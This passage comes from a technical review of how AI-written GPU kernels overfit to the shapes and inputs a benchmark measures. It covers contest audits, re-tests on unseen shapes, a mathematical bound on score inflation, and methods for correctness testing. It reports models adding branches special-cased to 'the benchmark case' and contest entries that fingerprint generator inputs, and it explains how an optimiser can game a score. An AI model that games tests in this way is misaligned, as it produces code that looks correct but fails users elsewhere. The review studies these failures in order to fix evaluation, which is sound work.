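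Only Younesian and colleagues tested enough kernels to give a failure rate, and that rate applies to fairly demanding shapes. A prime number such as 4,003 is an unlikely layer width but an ordinary sequence length. Opus 4.6 wrote the unseen configurations and was also one of the models tested, so it may have missed the same awkward cases when writing the configurations and when writing its kernels. The PyTorch-to-HIP category has only 24 operations, so a single operation changes a run's result by about four percentage points.

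Averages over many kernels can also hide large losses in a few. Chen and colleagues report that their stencil kernels kept 98% of their mean speedup on elongated grids, but that the weakest kernel fell from 3.42 times the baseline's speed on cubes to 2.70 times on thin slabs, keeping 79% of its speedup.

### Later re-tests

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, August 2026) re-examined kernels that other systems had accepted as correct. One of its checks changes the batch size, length or width of the input and skips any shape that the PyTorch reference cannot run.

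They applied it to 213 kernels from the AI CUDA Engineer's published archive, and 37 of them (17%) failed. This is fairly good evidence that shape caused the failures, because only one of the 213 gave wrong values in a separate test that varied the input values. However, the kernels were the first eligible ones in the archive, not a random sample. Each was written for a KernelBench task that specifies a single shape, so Zhang and colleagues would probably not call these failures. Shah and Shrestha hold that a kernel offered as a replacement for a PyTorch module should work wherever the module does.

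In a larger collection of 2,638 Triton kernels, 420 failed the shape check, or 18.1% of those it applied to. It is less certain that the new shape caused these failures, because 608 kernels in the same collection failed the test that varied the input values, and a kernel that is wrong at its original shape will probably be wrong at a new one too. The 18.1% is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the share that broke because of the new shape.

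Some of the kernels in this recent audit come from the AI CUDA Engineer's archive, which dates from early 2025. Younesian and colleagues' July 2026 follow-up used models from the spring. It compared agents on 44 tasks. On the 20 HIP tasks, AMD's specialised kernel agent reached a mean speedup of 9.04, compared with 6.08 for Claude Code with the same model.

No one seems to have published a re-test on unseen shapes yet for models released in the second half of 2026. Running one should be easy, because Younesian and colleagues released the script that generates their unseen configurations, though they kept the configurations themselves private to avoid contaminating later tests. AMD's *AgentKernelArena release notes* also list held-out shape tests among the features of version 0.2.0.

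## Competition winners tested on other allowed inputs

The kernels re-tested so far came from researchers' own search systems and benchmarks. In summer 2026 GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers, held four public competitions for fast linear algebra kernels and invited people to enter with their AI agents. For *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) ran the five top-ranked entries from each competition on further inputs. All 20 entries had passed the test cases used to rank them, but 18 failed on at least one new input.

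Outsiders can run this kind of audit because GPU MODE's platform publishes the entries after each contest, as its designers explain in *KernelBot*.

### The second QR contest

A QR factorisation writes a matrix A as the product of two matrices, Q and R. The columns of Q have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. The usual method works through A one column at a time, applying a reflection that zeroes that column's entries below the diagonal.

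Entrants had to factor batches of square matrices of 32-bit numbers. The harness checked each entry on 22 test cases, then checked and timed it on 12 more, the scored cases. The organisers ranked the entries that passed every check by the geometric mean of their times on NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The baseline, a PyTorch function that calls NVIDIA's QR routine, took 131 milliseconds. The winner took 1.22 milliseconds, a 107-fold speedup.

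The contest used square matrices of order (number of rows) 32, 176, 352, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, according to *Auto-research with codex* by sankalp, who came 12th out of 183. Seven of the scored cases were ordinary dense matrices. The other five had special structure, and sankalp's description implies that they were all of order 512 or 1,024.

An entry's output passes if every number in it is finite and

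‖R − QᵀA‖ ≤ 20nε‖A‖ and ‖QᵀQ − I‖ ≤ 100nε

where n is the order, I is the identity matrix, ε is 2⁻²³, and ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values in each column and takes the largest sum. The first condition limits how far the factors are from reproducing A, and the second how far Q is from having perpendicular columns of length 1. Both limits grow with n. At order 32, the first allows an error of about 0.008% of the size of A, and at order 4,096 about 1%.

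### Failures among the top five

Fountoulakis and colleagues used the organisers' input generator and checker. For each of the seven scored shapes, they generated matrices from ten families, with five settings for conditioning (how strongly small changes in a matrix affect results computed from it) and three random seeds. This gave 1,050 test cases, of which 945 are distinct because the generator sometimes ignores or adjusts the conditioning setting.

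| Entry | Rejected outputs, out of 1,050 | Families with failures, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 155 (15%) | 9 |
| Rank 2 | 46 (4%) | 2 |
| Rank 3 | 327 (31%) | 9 |
| Rank 4 | 3 (0.3%) | 1 |
| Rank 5 | 357 (34%) | 10 |
| NVIDIA's routine | 0 | 0 |
| NVIDIA's routine, input rounded to BF16 | 619 (59%) | 10 |

The winner's worst failures were on rank-deficient matrices, in which some columns are combinations of others. For every such matrix of order 32, 176 or 352, the winner returned factors containing non-finite values, which accounted for 45 of its 155 failures. The paper doesn't give the size of the errors in the other 110, so some may have failed only narrowly.

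The last row of the table is a control that deliberately discards precision. The checker rejected all 300 of the control's outputs at orders 32 and 176, but only 49 of 450 at the three largest orders. An entry could therefore lose a lot of accuracy on large matrices without failing the audit.

The fourth-ranked entry has a working fallback. On 311 of the 840 inputs outside the two simplest families, its output matched that of NVIDIA's routine bit for bit, which indicates that it had called that routine. Its three failures all came from its own fast methods, not from the fallback.

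Four of the five entries also contain fingerprints, which check whether the input looks like one of the generator's constructions at a scored order and, if so, run dedicated code. One entry checks four matrices in a batch of matrices of order 1,024. If those four look like the generator's nearly rank-deficient matrices, the entry skips 256 columns of every matrix in the batch. This saves a quarter of the column steps, but four matrices are weak evidence about the rest of the batch.

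### Structure, conditioning and size

All of these failures occurred at the scored matrix and batch sizes, which Fountoulakis and colleagues kept on purpose because the entries run different code for different shapes. The audit therefore provides no direct evidence of shape overfitting. Nobody has reported how these entries behave on matrices of order 500, or with a different number of matrices in the batch.

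The runner-up's 46 failures all came from matrices whose rows differ in scale and from batches that mix several levels of conditioning. For the other entries, structure seems to have mattered more than conditioning alone. Fountoulakis and colleagues separately tested each entry at each shape on matrices built to have a chosen condition number, looking for a level of conditioning at which it would fail. The difference between their two sets of totals implies that they found such a level in only 8 of the 35 combinations of entry and shape.

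Size still affected which structures caused failures. The winner failed on rank-deficient matrices at the three smallest orders. The scored cases included those orders, but apparently had rank-deficient matrices only at the middle orders. A test that varied the order using only dense matrices, or the structure using only order 512, would have missed this failure.

### Whether the rules allowed the failing inputs

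All 1,050 test cases came from the organisers' generator, and their checker applies the same limits to rank-deficient and badly conditioned matrices as to all others. NVIDIA's routine passed every case, so the limits were achievable. Together, these facts are a good argument for counting the inputs that caused failures as part of the declared domain.

These entries fail even the more permissive standard of Zhang and colleagues, who defend kernels that work at only one shape but require them to be correct for other values at that shape. An entrant could object that the contest rewarded only speed on twelve cases, though the paper quotes no reply from the organisers or entrants.

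A few of the failures might not recur. Fountoulakis and colleagues did not rerun the QR failures on a fresh machine, and their software was slightly newer than the contest's. But about a tenth of the test cases repeated an earlier input, and each repeat got the same verdict as before.

### The other three competitions

The other contests covered Cholesky factorisation, symmetric eigendecomposition and an earlier round of QR. Cholesky factorisation writes a symmetric positive-definite matrix as the product of a triangular matrix and its transpose. Symmetric eigendecomposition finds the directions along which a symmetric matrix only scales vectors, and the scaling factor for each.

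| Competition | Inputs per entry | Entries that failed, out of 5 | Entries whose failures recurred in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR, first round | 1,050 | 5 | Not rerun |
| QR, second round | 1,050 | 5 | Not rerun |
| Cholesky | 567 | 5 | 4 |
| Eigendecomposition | 996 | 3 | 3 |

The organisers tightened the QR checker between rounds, so judging the first-round entries by the checker used in their round is fairer. Under that checker, they failed 193, 73, 73, 245 and 3 of the 1,050 cases. The first round scored entries only on dense matrices, while the audit used the second round's ten families, so it is less clear that first-round entrants should have expected such inputs.

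For Cholesky and eigendecomposition, a failure counted only if NVIDIA's routine passed on the same input. One Cholesky entry failed on 85 inputs, but it passed all 15 runs when Fountoulakis and colleagues retested it three times on each of five of those inputs. They do not know why the results differed. The paper does not break down the failures in these two contests by input size or structure.

Eigendecomposition had the fewest failing entries, but this may not mean that its kernels were better. At large orders, the checker accepted results that the control had computed from inputs rounded to 8-bit numbers. The eigendecomposition audit also left out 40 inputs on which NVIDIA's solver failed.

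Twinkle, an AI agent that worked on one eigendecomposition entry, explains in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* why such kernels contain so many special cases. The thirteen scored workloads ranged from twenty matrices of order 32 to eight of order 2,048, with several kinds of structure, and no single method suited them all. Its program therefore examined each matrix and sent it to a suitable solver, with NVIDIA's solver as the fallback. On one workload, where nearly all the eigenvalues were close to 1 or −1, a dedicated method took 8.4 milliseconds, while a general solver took more than 100. That speedup alone improves the geometric mean of all thirteen workloads by a factor of at least (100 ÷ 8.4)^(1/13), or about 1.21.

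The same techniques can produce wrong results if the program misclassifies the matrix. A shortcut for matrices of rank 384 saves time, but Twinkle warns that on a full-rank matrix it gives a wrong result without raising an error. Several of Twinkle's methods passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

### AI's part in the entries

Fountoulakis and colleagues present their work as an assessment of AI-generated kernels, but they explain how only one of the five entries from the second QR round was made. Its entrant, Mike Lutz, who came fifth and was new to QR, described running nearly 2,000 experiments with coding agents in fifteen days. His entry had the most failures of the five.

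According to *Coding Agents Won a GPU Contest* (highlearningrate, 2026), Ravi Theja came fifth in the Cholesky contest after more than 500 submissions by coding agents and reported a speedup of 9.55. His entry was presumably among the five that failed the audit.

The audit has no group of entries known to be handwritten, so it can't show whether AI-written kernels fail more often than others. It does show that entries could rank high or pass every contest check and still fail at the scored shapes.

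### An agent steered by the leaderboard

sankalp's account gives the clearest picture of how the scoring shaped the work. Over 14 days, sankalp made more than 1,500 submissions using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.5. A command-line tool let the agent test, time and submit kernels without help. After each submission, the agent received a time for every shape as well as the overall score, and it kept both in a log.

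Orders 512 and 1,024 seem to have made up seven of the twelve scored cases. Halving the time at those two orders would cut the geometric mean by about a third, since 2^(−7/12) is about 0.67. Halving the time at order 32 would cut it by only 6%. In the first prompts, sankalp therefore told the agent to optimise orders 512 and 1,024. sankalp later told it to beat the best time so far at order 512 and to use NVIDIA's library only as a fallback. The agent worked on this goal for more than a day.

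sankalp also asked the agent which values it could change from run-time inputs into constants, and one such change saved 200 microseconds. Late in the contest, kernels written for fixed shapes, with some of their sums merged, brought the geometric mean from about 2.5 milliseconds down to 2.0. The final figure was 1.8.

After the contest, sankalp looked through the top ten entries and found that the faster kernels detected the kind of matrix they had received and exploited it. sankalp regretted not pushing the agent further in that direction. Fountoulakis and colleagues did not audit sankalp's entry, so this account is evidence of what the scoring encouraged, but not of how the kernel behaves on other inputs.

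The 232x speedup that sankalp reports also needs correcting. It is more than twice the winner's 107x because some entrants measured against a baseline time of 419 milliseconds. Fountoulakis and colleagues found 48 submissions of the baseline in the contest data, and only two came close to that time. The speedup is about 73x when measured against the median of those 48, which is 131 milliseconds.

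### Custom kernels for two shapes out of eight

An entry can be openly specialised to the contest's shapes and still be safe on others. An earlier GPU MODE contest for matrix multiplication listed eight shapes. *GPUMODE Matmul v2* (Brian, 2026) describes an entry that uses custom Triton kernels for only two of them and PyTorch for everything else. The entry came first on the NVIDIA L4. Brian does not mention any use of AI.

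Brian put most of the work into the largest shape, 4,096 × 5,120 × 4,096, because it contributed the most to the contest score. With PyTorch alone, the eight shapes took about 3.0 milliseconds in total, and this shape accounted for 2.2 of them. The two kernels use different settings, and the one for the largest shape also specifies which data the GPU should keep in its cache. On Brian's own test machine, the score fell from 3,011 to 2,840 microseconds, a 1.06× speedup.

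As a simple guard and fallback, the code compares the input's dimensions with the two supported shapes and calls PyTorch if neither matches. A matrix with one extra row still gets a correct result, but without the speedup.

Brian had planned a third custom kernel, for 2,048 × 2,048 × 2,048, but dropped it because its output did not match the reference. Brian gives no cause, but partial tiles can't explain the mismatch because the tile sizes divided 2,048 exactly. The code was correct at two shapes but wrong at a third that looks just as regular, which is a good reason for a guard to accept only shapes the developer has tested.

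### Fast on four GPUs at the same shapes

A kernel tuned on a narrow benchmark can also do well outside it. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues introduced TTT-Discover in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (January 2026). The method keeps training a language model while it works on a single problem. They applied it to an earlier GPU MODE contest on TriMul, an operation from the protein-folding program AlphaFold. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote 512 candidate kernels in each of 50 training steps. The reward was inversely proportional to the geometric mean of the running times on the contest's fixed list of shapes, or zero if the output was wrong.

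During training, they timed kernels only on the NVIDIA H100, but they also reported results on three other GPUs:

| GPU | Best human entry | TTT-Discover | Speedup over the human entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,371 µs | 1,161 µs | 1.18 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,532 µs | 2,198 µs | 2.06 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,039 µs | 914 µs | 1.14 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,516 µs | 1,556 µs | 1.62 |

The result is impressive, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose the kernels partly by timing them on the other GPUs. For each of those GPUs, they timed the 20 candidates with the best training scores, plus 20 random correct ones from every tenth step, and reported the fastest of these roughly 120 kernels. The figures for the other three GPUs therefore do not show how a single kernel tuned for the H100 would have performed there.

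The method was less successful in a contest for an attention kernel. Training used timings from an NVIDIA H200, and the resulting kernels were then measured on the MI300X. The best came within about 1% of the top human entry's time but did not beat it.

Much of the TriMul speedup depends little on the particular chip. The H100 kernel fuses several small operations, which saves memory traffic on any GPU. It uses the manufacturer's library for the large matrix multiplication, and that library has its own settings for each GPU. The contest's organisers reviewed the work and confirmed this strategy, but warned that storing intermediate results as 16-bit numbers could cause numerical problems in full workloads.

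Every GPU ran the same list of shapes, so these results don't show that the kernels would do well at other shapes. A kernel with a missing mask or a loop limited to 64 channels can pass at every measured shape on any GPU and still give wrong answers at others.

Changing the GPU does provide a little evidence about a kernel's speed on other input shapes. A kernel with 132 equal tiles finishes in one wave on a chip with 132 multiprocessors but needs two on an A100, which has 108. Changing the chip can therefore disrupt the fit between tiles and multiprocessors, just as adding a row to the input can. A kernel that stays fast on four GPUs probably doesn't depend on one such fit. But its general code path for other input sizes, if it has one, may never have run.

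The published H100 kernel suggests that this one would generalise fairly well. It reads its dimensions at run time, rounds the number of tiles up and masks the edges. But it has one hidden limit. The step that produces the final output loads the whole hidden dimension (the width of the kernel's intermediate arrays) as a single tile, and Triton requires tile widths to be powers of two. At a width of 96, the kernel would fail to compile on any GPU. The contest's widths must all have been powers of two, since the kernel passed.

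## Why search tends to specialise

Gallego's searches, the coding agents and the competition entries differ in many ways, but each ranked kernels by their results on a short list of inputs. Four premises lead from such a ranking to specialised kernels:

1. The score depends only on the measured shapes.
2. A program can read its own input shape at almost no cost.
3. A kernel that has to do well on only a few shapes has fewer constraints to meet than a general one, so it can be faster on them.
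4. The search keeps whichever kernel scores higher.

If all four premises hold, a search will sometimes prefer a specialised kernel to a general one, and the kernel's score won't show how it behaves on other shapes. The strength of this tendency depends on how far each premise holds in a given search.

### How well the premises hold

The premise about the score holds by construction in KernelBench and in Gallego's searches. It holds only partly for robust-kbench, where Lange and colleagues checked correctness at several sizes but timed kernels at one. A score can also discourage special cases without measuring more shapes. In *CUDA-L2*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write matrix multiplication kernels and subtracted a penalty for long code from its reward, so each extra branch increases the penalty.

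A kernel can check its input shape with little overhead. Checking the input values adds more overhead because the kernel has to read the data, as with the ReLU shortcut.

Every kernel that is correct on the whole declared domain is also correct on the measured shapes, but the reverse isn't true. The best score among kernels that only have to pass on the measured shapes is therefore at least as high as the best score among general ones. Only measurement can show whether it is higher. Zhang and colleagues offer a 64-channel kernel as an example, but it doesn't separate the benefit of the constant from that of fusion.

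Su and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. For one shape, with M = 8,192, N = 512 and K = 2,048, they report how the result depends on the height of the tile:

| Tile height | Speed relative to NVIDIA's auto-tuned library |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.4% faster |
| 160 | 15.2% faster |
| 256 | 15.7% slower |

A tile height of 160 does not divide 8,192 evenly, so the kernel pads the matrix to 8,320 rows, which adds 1.6% more work but is worth it. Knowing the shape clearly helps in choosing a tile size. Across the 1,000 optimised shapes, the chosen tile height tends to rise with the number of rows (a correlation of 0.65) and the tile width with the number of columns (0.71).

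But a kernel with a sound guard and fallback is also correct on the whole domain, and the guard adds very little run time. The best general program should therefore score almost as well as the best specialised one. Gemini's sampling kernel kept a general routine and still did as well on the measured sizes as Opus's, which did not keep one. So the third premise explains why kernels contain special code for the measured shapes, but not why their other code is so often poor.

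The selection rule explains that. If a model uses a round of one of Gallego's searches to repair a slow fallback, the score stays the same, so the search discards the repair unless timing noise favours it. If the model instead speeds up a measured shape but damages the fallback, the search keeps both changes. In a short search, working on the fallback also uses up one of the few rounds available for improving the score.

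A search can select a kernel that is slower than the seed on some of the measured shapes. Opus's kernel for the Ising model ran at 0.96 times the seed's speed on the two larger measured grids, but the search kept it because it was faster on the smallest. Its overall score of 1.13 implies a speedup of about 1.57 on that grid. The score is a geometric mean, so the same relative gain counts equally on any shape, and a search can improve its score wherever gains are easiest.

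### No intention to cheat is needed

This argument does not assume that the optimiser intends to overfit. Automatic tuning programs have no intentions, yet the default settings in the CLBlast library were overfitted.

Language models can describe what they are doing, and Gallego published their explanations. Opus described its sumcheck branch as a fast path for "the benchmark case", and GPT-5.5 wrote that it could use a branch in its fluid-flow kernel because "the benchmark sizes are already known". Both models thus gave the benchmark as their reason for specialising. This is not evidence of an intention to deceive, because they disclosed it in explanations that the harness had requested. The prompt had also told them exactly how the score worked.

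In other cases, such as Opus's carry-less multiplication kernel, there is no sign that the specialisation was deliberate. A prompt that forbids cheating might prevent the deliberate branches, but it could hardly prevent an unnoticed side effect.

### How feedback weakens a score

Gallego also models the search mathematically to study how far a kernel's measured score can exceed its true score. The model uses ideas from adaptive data analysis, the study of what goes wrong when people use the same data both to choose a hypothesis and to test it. Gallego assumes that the measured configurations are independent random draws from all those the kernel should handle. The measured score is the kernel's average payoff on these draws, and the true score is its expected payoff on a new one.

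The upper bound says that, with probability at least 1 − β, no kernel in the search has a measured score more than r above its true score, where

r = B × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

- B is the range of possible payoffs, which is 1 if the payoff is a fraction of the hardware limit.
- k is the total feedback that the optimiser receives, in bits. One yes-or-no answer is one bit.
- N is the number of measured configurations.
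- β is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof is a counting argument. Each yes-or-no answer can send the optimiser down one of two paths, so k bits of feedback can lead to at most 2^(k+1) different kernels, including the seed. For any one kernel fixed in advance, the average of N random draws exceeds the true mean by r or more with probability at most e^(−2Nr²/B²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Multiplying this bound by the number of possible kernels, setting the result equal to β and solving for r gives the formula. The formula holds for any optimiser, even an adversarial one.

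Take a search of ten rounds in which the harness reveals only whether each new kernel beat the current best. Then k = 10, and with three configurations and β = 0.05:

1. (10 + 1) × ln 2 is about 7.62.
2. ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00, which makes 10.62 in total.
3. Dividing by 2 × 3 gives 1.77, and the square root of that is about 1.33.

So r is about 1.33 B. Since two scores can never differ by more than B, this guarantees nothing. The formula gives these values in other cases:

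| Feedback over ten rounds | Bits | Configurations | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 0.78 B |
| One yes-or-no answer per round | 10 | 3 | 1.33 B |
| Three 64-bit timings per round | 1,920 | 3 | 14.9 B |
| One yes-or-no answer per round | 10 | About 530 | 0.1 B |

Gallego's figure of 14.9 B is for the feedback that the real harness returns. It counts all 64 bits of every timing, although noise makes most of them meaningless. If only seven bits of each timing carried information, r would still be about 5 B.

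The value is 0.78 B even without any feedback, because three random configurations are too few to say much about a kernel, even if nobody optimised it against them. A large r means that this method can't rule out an inflated score, not that the score is inflated.

Adding configurations may lower r less than the formula suggests. Gallego calculates that with 1,920 bits of feedback, it would take about 67,000 configurations to bring r down to 0.1 B. This assumes that the harness still returns only three timings per round. If it returned one for every configuration, k would grow in proportion to N, and r would stay near 14.9 B.

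### An optimiser that achieves the inflation

The lower bound shows that scores can rise in this way. It assumes that a program can sort configurations into m equally likely groups, such as sizes, and can be better or worse than a reference kernel by σ in any combination of those groups. A program can do this by branching on the input size.

Suppose there are 12 equally likely sizes and 48 random measured configurations. Each size should come up about four times, but by chance some will come up more often than others. The optimiser exploits this as follows:

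1. It arranges the 12 sizes in six pairs.
2. For each pair, it submits a kernel that is better than the reference by σ at one size and worse by σ at the other, and asks whether this kernel scores higher than the reference. The answer reveals which of the two sizes is more common among the measured configurations.
3. After six answers, it builds a kernel that is better at the more common size in every pair and worse at the other.

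Because all the sizes are equally likely in use, the gains and losses cancel and the final kernel's true score equals the reference's, but its measured score is higher. If one size in a pair came up six times in the benchmark and the other twice, that pair alone adds (6 − 2) × σ/48, or σ/12, to the measured score.

In general, the expected inflation is at least

(σ/8) × √(m/N)

as long as m is an even number no greater than N/4. With m = 12, N = 48 and σ at its largest possible value of B/2, this guarantees about 3 points on a scale of 100. In Gallego's simulations the actual figure was about 14 points, for six yes-or-no answers.

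The method uses k = m/2 bits, so the inflation grows in proportion to √(k/N). When k is large, r also grows in proportion to √(k/N), so the upper bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor for programs that can recognise configurations. A computer has checked the proofs, assuming two classical inequalities.

The theorem shows that a particular strategy inflates the score, but only experiments can show whether a language model adopts anything like it. Gallego therefore overstates the result by describing it as a proof that gaming is inevitable.

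### Where a fixed grid departs from the model

Real benchmarks rarely draw their configurations at random. Gallego's three configurations per task were fixed and chosen by hand, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to them and 1.33 B is only an illustration. The lower bound doesn't strictly apply either, because all three configurations are recognisable, far more than N/4. The model also averages payoffs arithmetically, while the harness takes a geometric mean and gives zero for any wrong output.

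Gallego argues that a fixed grid makes things easier for the optimiser. The strategy in the proof must infer which sizes are over-represented, while an optimiser facing a fixed grid can read the sizes from the feedback. Suppose a kernel meant to handle 1,000 equally common sizes reaches 90% of the hardware limit on the three measured sizes and 10% on the rest. Its measured score is 0.9 and its true score is about 0.10. Only the range of the score limits how large this gap can be.

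This is right for an optimiser that branches on exact sizes. But for a kernel whose speed changes smoothly with size, three well-spaced sizes may be more informative than three random ones, which could all be small. A fixed grid of sizes is a reasonable way to measure a kernel that nobody has optimised against that grid.

### Habit as a separate cause

A kernel can also be slow on new shapes because the model gave too little weight to the measured ones. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* provides evidence of this from kernels that models wrote in one attempt with no feedback. Redko and colleagues used two versions of the prompt. One gave the size only in the reference code, while the other repeated it at the end and told the model to treat it as the main target for optimisation.

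The two prompts gave nearly identical results. Since both contained the size, this comparison alone doesn't show that the models ignored it. The better evidence is their habit of choosing the same settings at every size. These are the most common ones:

| Operation | Usual setting | Share of kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 256 threads per block | 36% to 43.5% |
| Matrix multiplication | Tile dimensions of 32 | 25.5% to 27.5% for each dimension |
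| Fused convolution | 256 threads per block | 79% to 82% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 78% for three tile values in matrix multiplication is hard to reconcile with these shares from its appendix. One kernel can set all three tile dimensions to 32, so the 78% may come from adding overlapping shares. The strongest habit, in the fused convolution, was also almost harmless.

A model's habitual choice of settings can look like overfitting. The usual softmax setting of 256 threads was the best one for the 256 × 4,096 input but took 1.76 times as long as the best setting at the largest size, so a kernel measured only on the smaller input would seem to have overfitted to it. But a model that always chooses 256 threads would have written the same kernel if the benchmark had measured only the larger input. Repeating the search with different measured shapes can help separate the two causes,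 because the choice should change with the shapes only if it was overfitted.

A model can also keep its habits despite feedback. In a further experiment, Redko and colleagues fixed the kernel code and let gpt-oss-120b, an open model, choose only the settings. They compared it with Optuna, a standard tuning program, giving each 50 trials on each of 18 workloads. Optuna found the faster settings on 14. For matrix multiplication, the model never tried a tile height above 132, and its best kernels took about 8% longer on average than Optuna's. This is the reverse of overfitting, because the model's settings were not the best available even for the shape they were measured on.

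Language models can sometimes use shape information. Lange and colleagues found that adding the input shape to the prompt could make the kernels from their search faster, and the GPT-5.5 kernels that Gallego examined branch on exact sizes. Redko and colleagues tested only two open models on this question, both less capable than the current leading ones. Unlike a single attempt without feedback, a search loop can also reward a good choice of settings even if the model made it by accident.

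### Why most wins still transfer

An obvious objection is that 37 of Gallego's 53 wins passed the held-out test. If search favours specialisation, why did most kernels generalise?

The premises imply only that specialised code can score higher. Often a general improvement scores higher still, or is easier to find. General improvements are likely to win when all shapes run the same code and have the same bottleneck. For example, fusing seven passes over memory into one helps at any large size, even if the model considered only one size.

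Two of Gallego's cryptographic tasks illustrate the difference. In a hashing task, the same routine takes up most of the running time in both the measured and held-out settings. After Gallego removed the held-out setting from the task description, all three models still wrote kernels that ran at least 10 times as fast as the seed in that setting. In a lattice-based encryption task, the held-out setting changes the arithmetic. GPT-5.5's kernel had a held-out speedup of 2.31 when the description named that setting and 0.68 when it didn't. The other two models' kernels transferred without the hint, so a change in the arithmetic doesn't always lead to overfitting.

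General improvements should also be easier to find in a slow seed kernel. Once a model has made them, many of the remaining improvements may be specific to a few shapes. Gallego's cryptographic results fit this idea loosely. Of the 8 wins with a measured speedup below 1.5, 4 failed to transfer, compared with 5 of the 24 wins with larger speedups. These samples are small, and the difference could have a simpler explanation, since a speedup of 1.3 doesn't have to shrink much to fall below the threshold of 1.05.

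### Scoring on more shapes

The most direct remedy is to put more shapes in the score. If a special case makes a kernel s times as fast on one of n measured shapes and changes nothing else, the geometric mean rises by a factor of s^(1/n). For a special case that doubles the speed on one shape:

| Measured shapes | Gain in the score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 16 | 4.4% |
| 50 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% |

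A general improvement that doubles the speed on every shape doubles the score in every row. A longer list therefore makes special cases less rewarding, and with 1,000 shapes the gain from a single special case would usually be smaller than the timing noise.

An average over several shapes can still hide a slowdown on one of them. *CAKE* (2026) describes a search on a small matrix multiplication kernel that reached a geometric mean speedup of 1.274 over four shapes, although one shape ran at 0.940 times the baseline's speed. A follow-up search aimed at that shape raised its speedup to 1.020 and the mean to 1.334. That improvement alone would have raised the mean only to about 1.30, so the other shapes must also have improved on average, and in this case speeding them up did not require slowing one down.

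The choice of average also matters. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a contest scored on mean running time across all workloads, which gives most weight to the slowest shapes. Opus's Ising kernel would probably have failed under that rule. If running time is proportional to the number of grid cells, its 4% losses on the two larger grids outweigh its gain on the smallest, and the total time rises by almost 4%. But a search scored this way could neglect small inputs, because they hardly affect the total. Another option is to reject any kernel that slows down a measured shape, though with noisy timings the search would also reject some good kernels.

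The contest system in that paper adds a separate code path for some shapes only when profiling shows they have a different bottleneck. Meta's system, described in *KernelEvolve* (2025), searches over the range of shapes that occur in production. In one case study, its fused kernel was at least as fast as the baseline on every configuration tested, and 1.2 to 2 times as fast on most of them. This shows that a search can avoid slowdowns across a range of shapes, but it is weaker evidence about shapes outside that range.

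Search mainly uses GPU time. Lange and colleagues estimate that optimising one kernel for a single configuration took up to two hours on four GPUs and about $5 in model fees. They write that achieving gains across the whole range of input shapes remains a challenge. The problem is older than language models. According to *FTuner* (2024), earlier tuning programs could in theory find good code for every possible shape, but this would take significant time and computing power.

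Optimising for many shapes takes a lot of GPU time. Su and colleagues optimised matrix multiplication for 1,000 shapes, covering every combination of ten values for each of the three dimensions. They timed each kernel for at least 30 seconds after a 10-second warm-up, so measuring just one kernel per shape takes at least 11 hours of GPU time, and a search has to measure many candidates. Their kernels were faster than NVIDIA's auto-tuned library on 793 of the 1,000 shapes, and 11.4% faster on average across all 1,000.

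The system specialises on a large scale, since it tunes its code to each shape. A user with any other shape would need a fallback or a new search. The list is also less varied than its length suggests. All ten values, from 64 to 16,384, are multiples of 64, so a kernel with 64 by 64 tiles could pass on all 1,000 shapes without edge masks.

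## Testing correctness across the declared domain

Since even 1,000 shapes can miss a mistake if they are all multiples of 64, a correctness test has to take its shapes from the whole declared domain. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the range of each dimension and the relations between dimensions.
2. Generate valid shapes from that description, some at random and some chosen because kernels often fail there.
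3. Run the kernel on each shape, and run a trusted reference on the same inputs at higher precision.
4. Compare the outputs, with a tolerance based on the rounding error that a correct kernel would make.
5. Record wrong answers, crashes and explicit rejections separately.

### Generating valid shapes

The arrays given to a kernel must have compatible shapes. For example, an M × K matrix can only multiply a matrix with K rows. If a generator picks each array's dimensions separately from ten possible values, the inner dimensions match in only about one test in ten, and the rest are useless.

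In *The Correctness Illusion*, Sarkar avoids this by naming the shared dimensions. For example, the description of matrix multiplication lists possible values for M, K and N, and gives the input shapes as M × K and K × N. For each test, the generator picks one value per name and uses those values to set the shape of every array. All the choices come from a stored seed, so anyone can repeat a failure exactly. The tool also looks for a smaller input that still fails. For one faulty softmax kernel, it reduced the input to a single row of three numbers, which is much easier to debug than a batch of long rows.

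The generator must handle other relations the same way. For example, if a layer's width must be a multiple of its number of attention heads, the generator can pick the number of heads and the size of each head, then multiply them to get the width.

A configuration also includes settings other than shape. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) combines shapes with number formats, memory layouts and parameters such as the axis of a sum, and a kernel must pass every combination. Twenty shapes, three formats, three layouts and four axes make 720 tests, so a tester with a long list of shapes may have to pick the other settings at random for most of them.

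### The reference and the tolerance

A reference that runs at the kernel's own precision also has rounding errors, so a difference between the two outputs could come from either one. Sarkar therefore computes the reference in 64-bit numbers on the CPU and rounds the result to the kernel's output format. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, does the same by default. For tests in 16-bit formats, Shah and Shrestha first round the inputs to 16 bits and give those values to the reference as well, so that precision lost in rounding the inputs isn't counted as kernel error.

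The right tolerance depends on the shape, because a longer sum accumulates more rounding error. Shah and Shrestha use roughly

tolerance = 4 × ε × √N × scale

where ε is the relative precision of the number format, N is the number of terms in the sum and scale reflects the size of the values. For 32-bit numbers, with ε at about 0.00000012, this gives 0.00003 times the scale for 4,096 terms and 0.00017 times the scale for 131,072.

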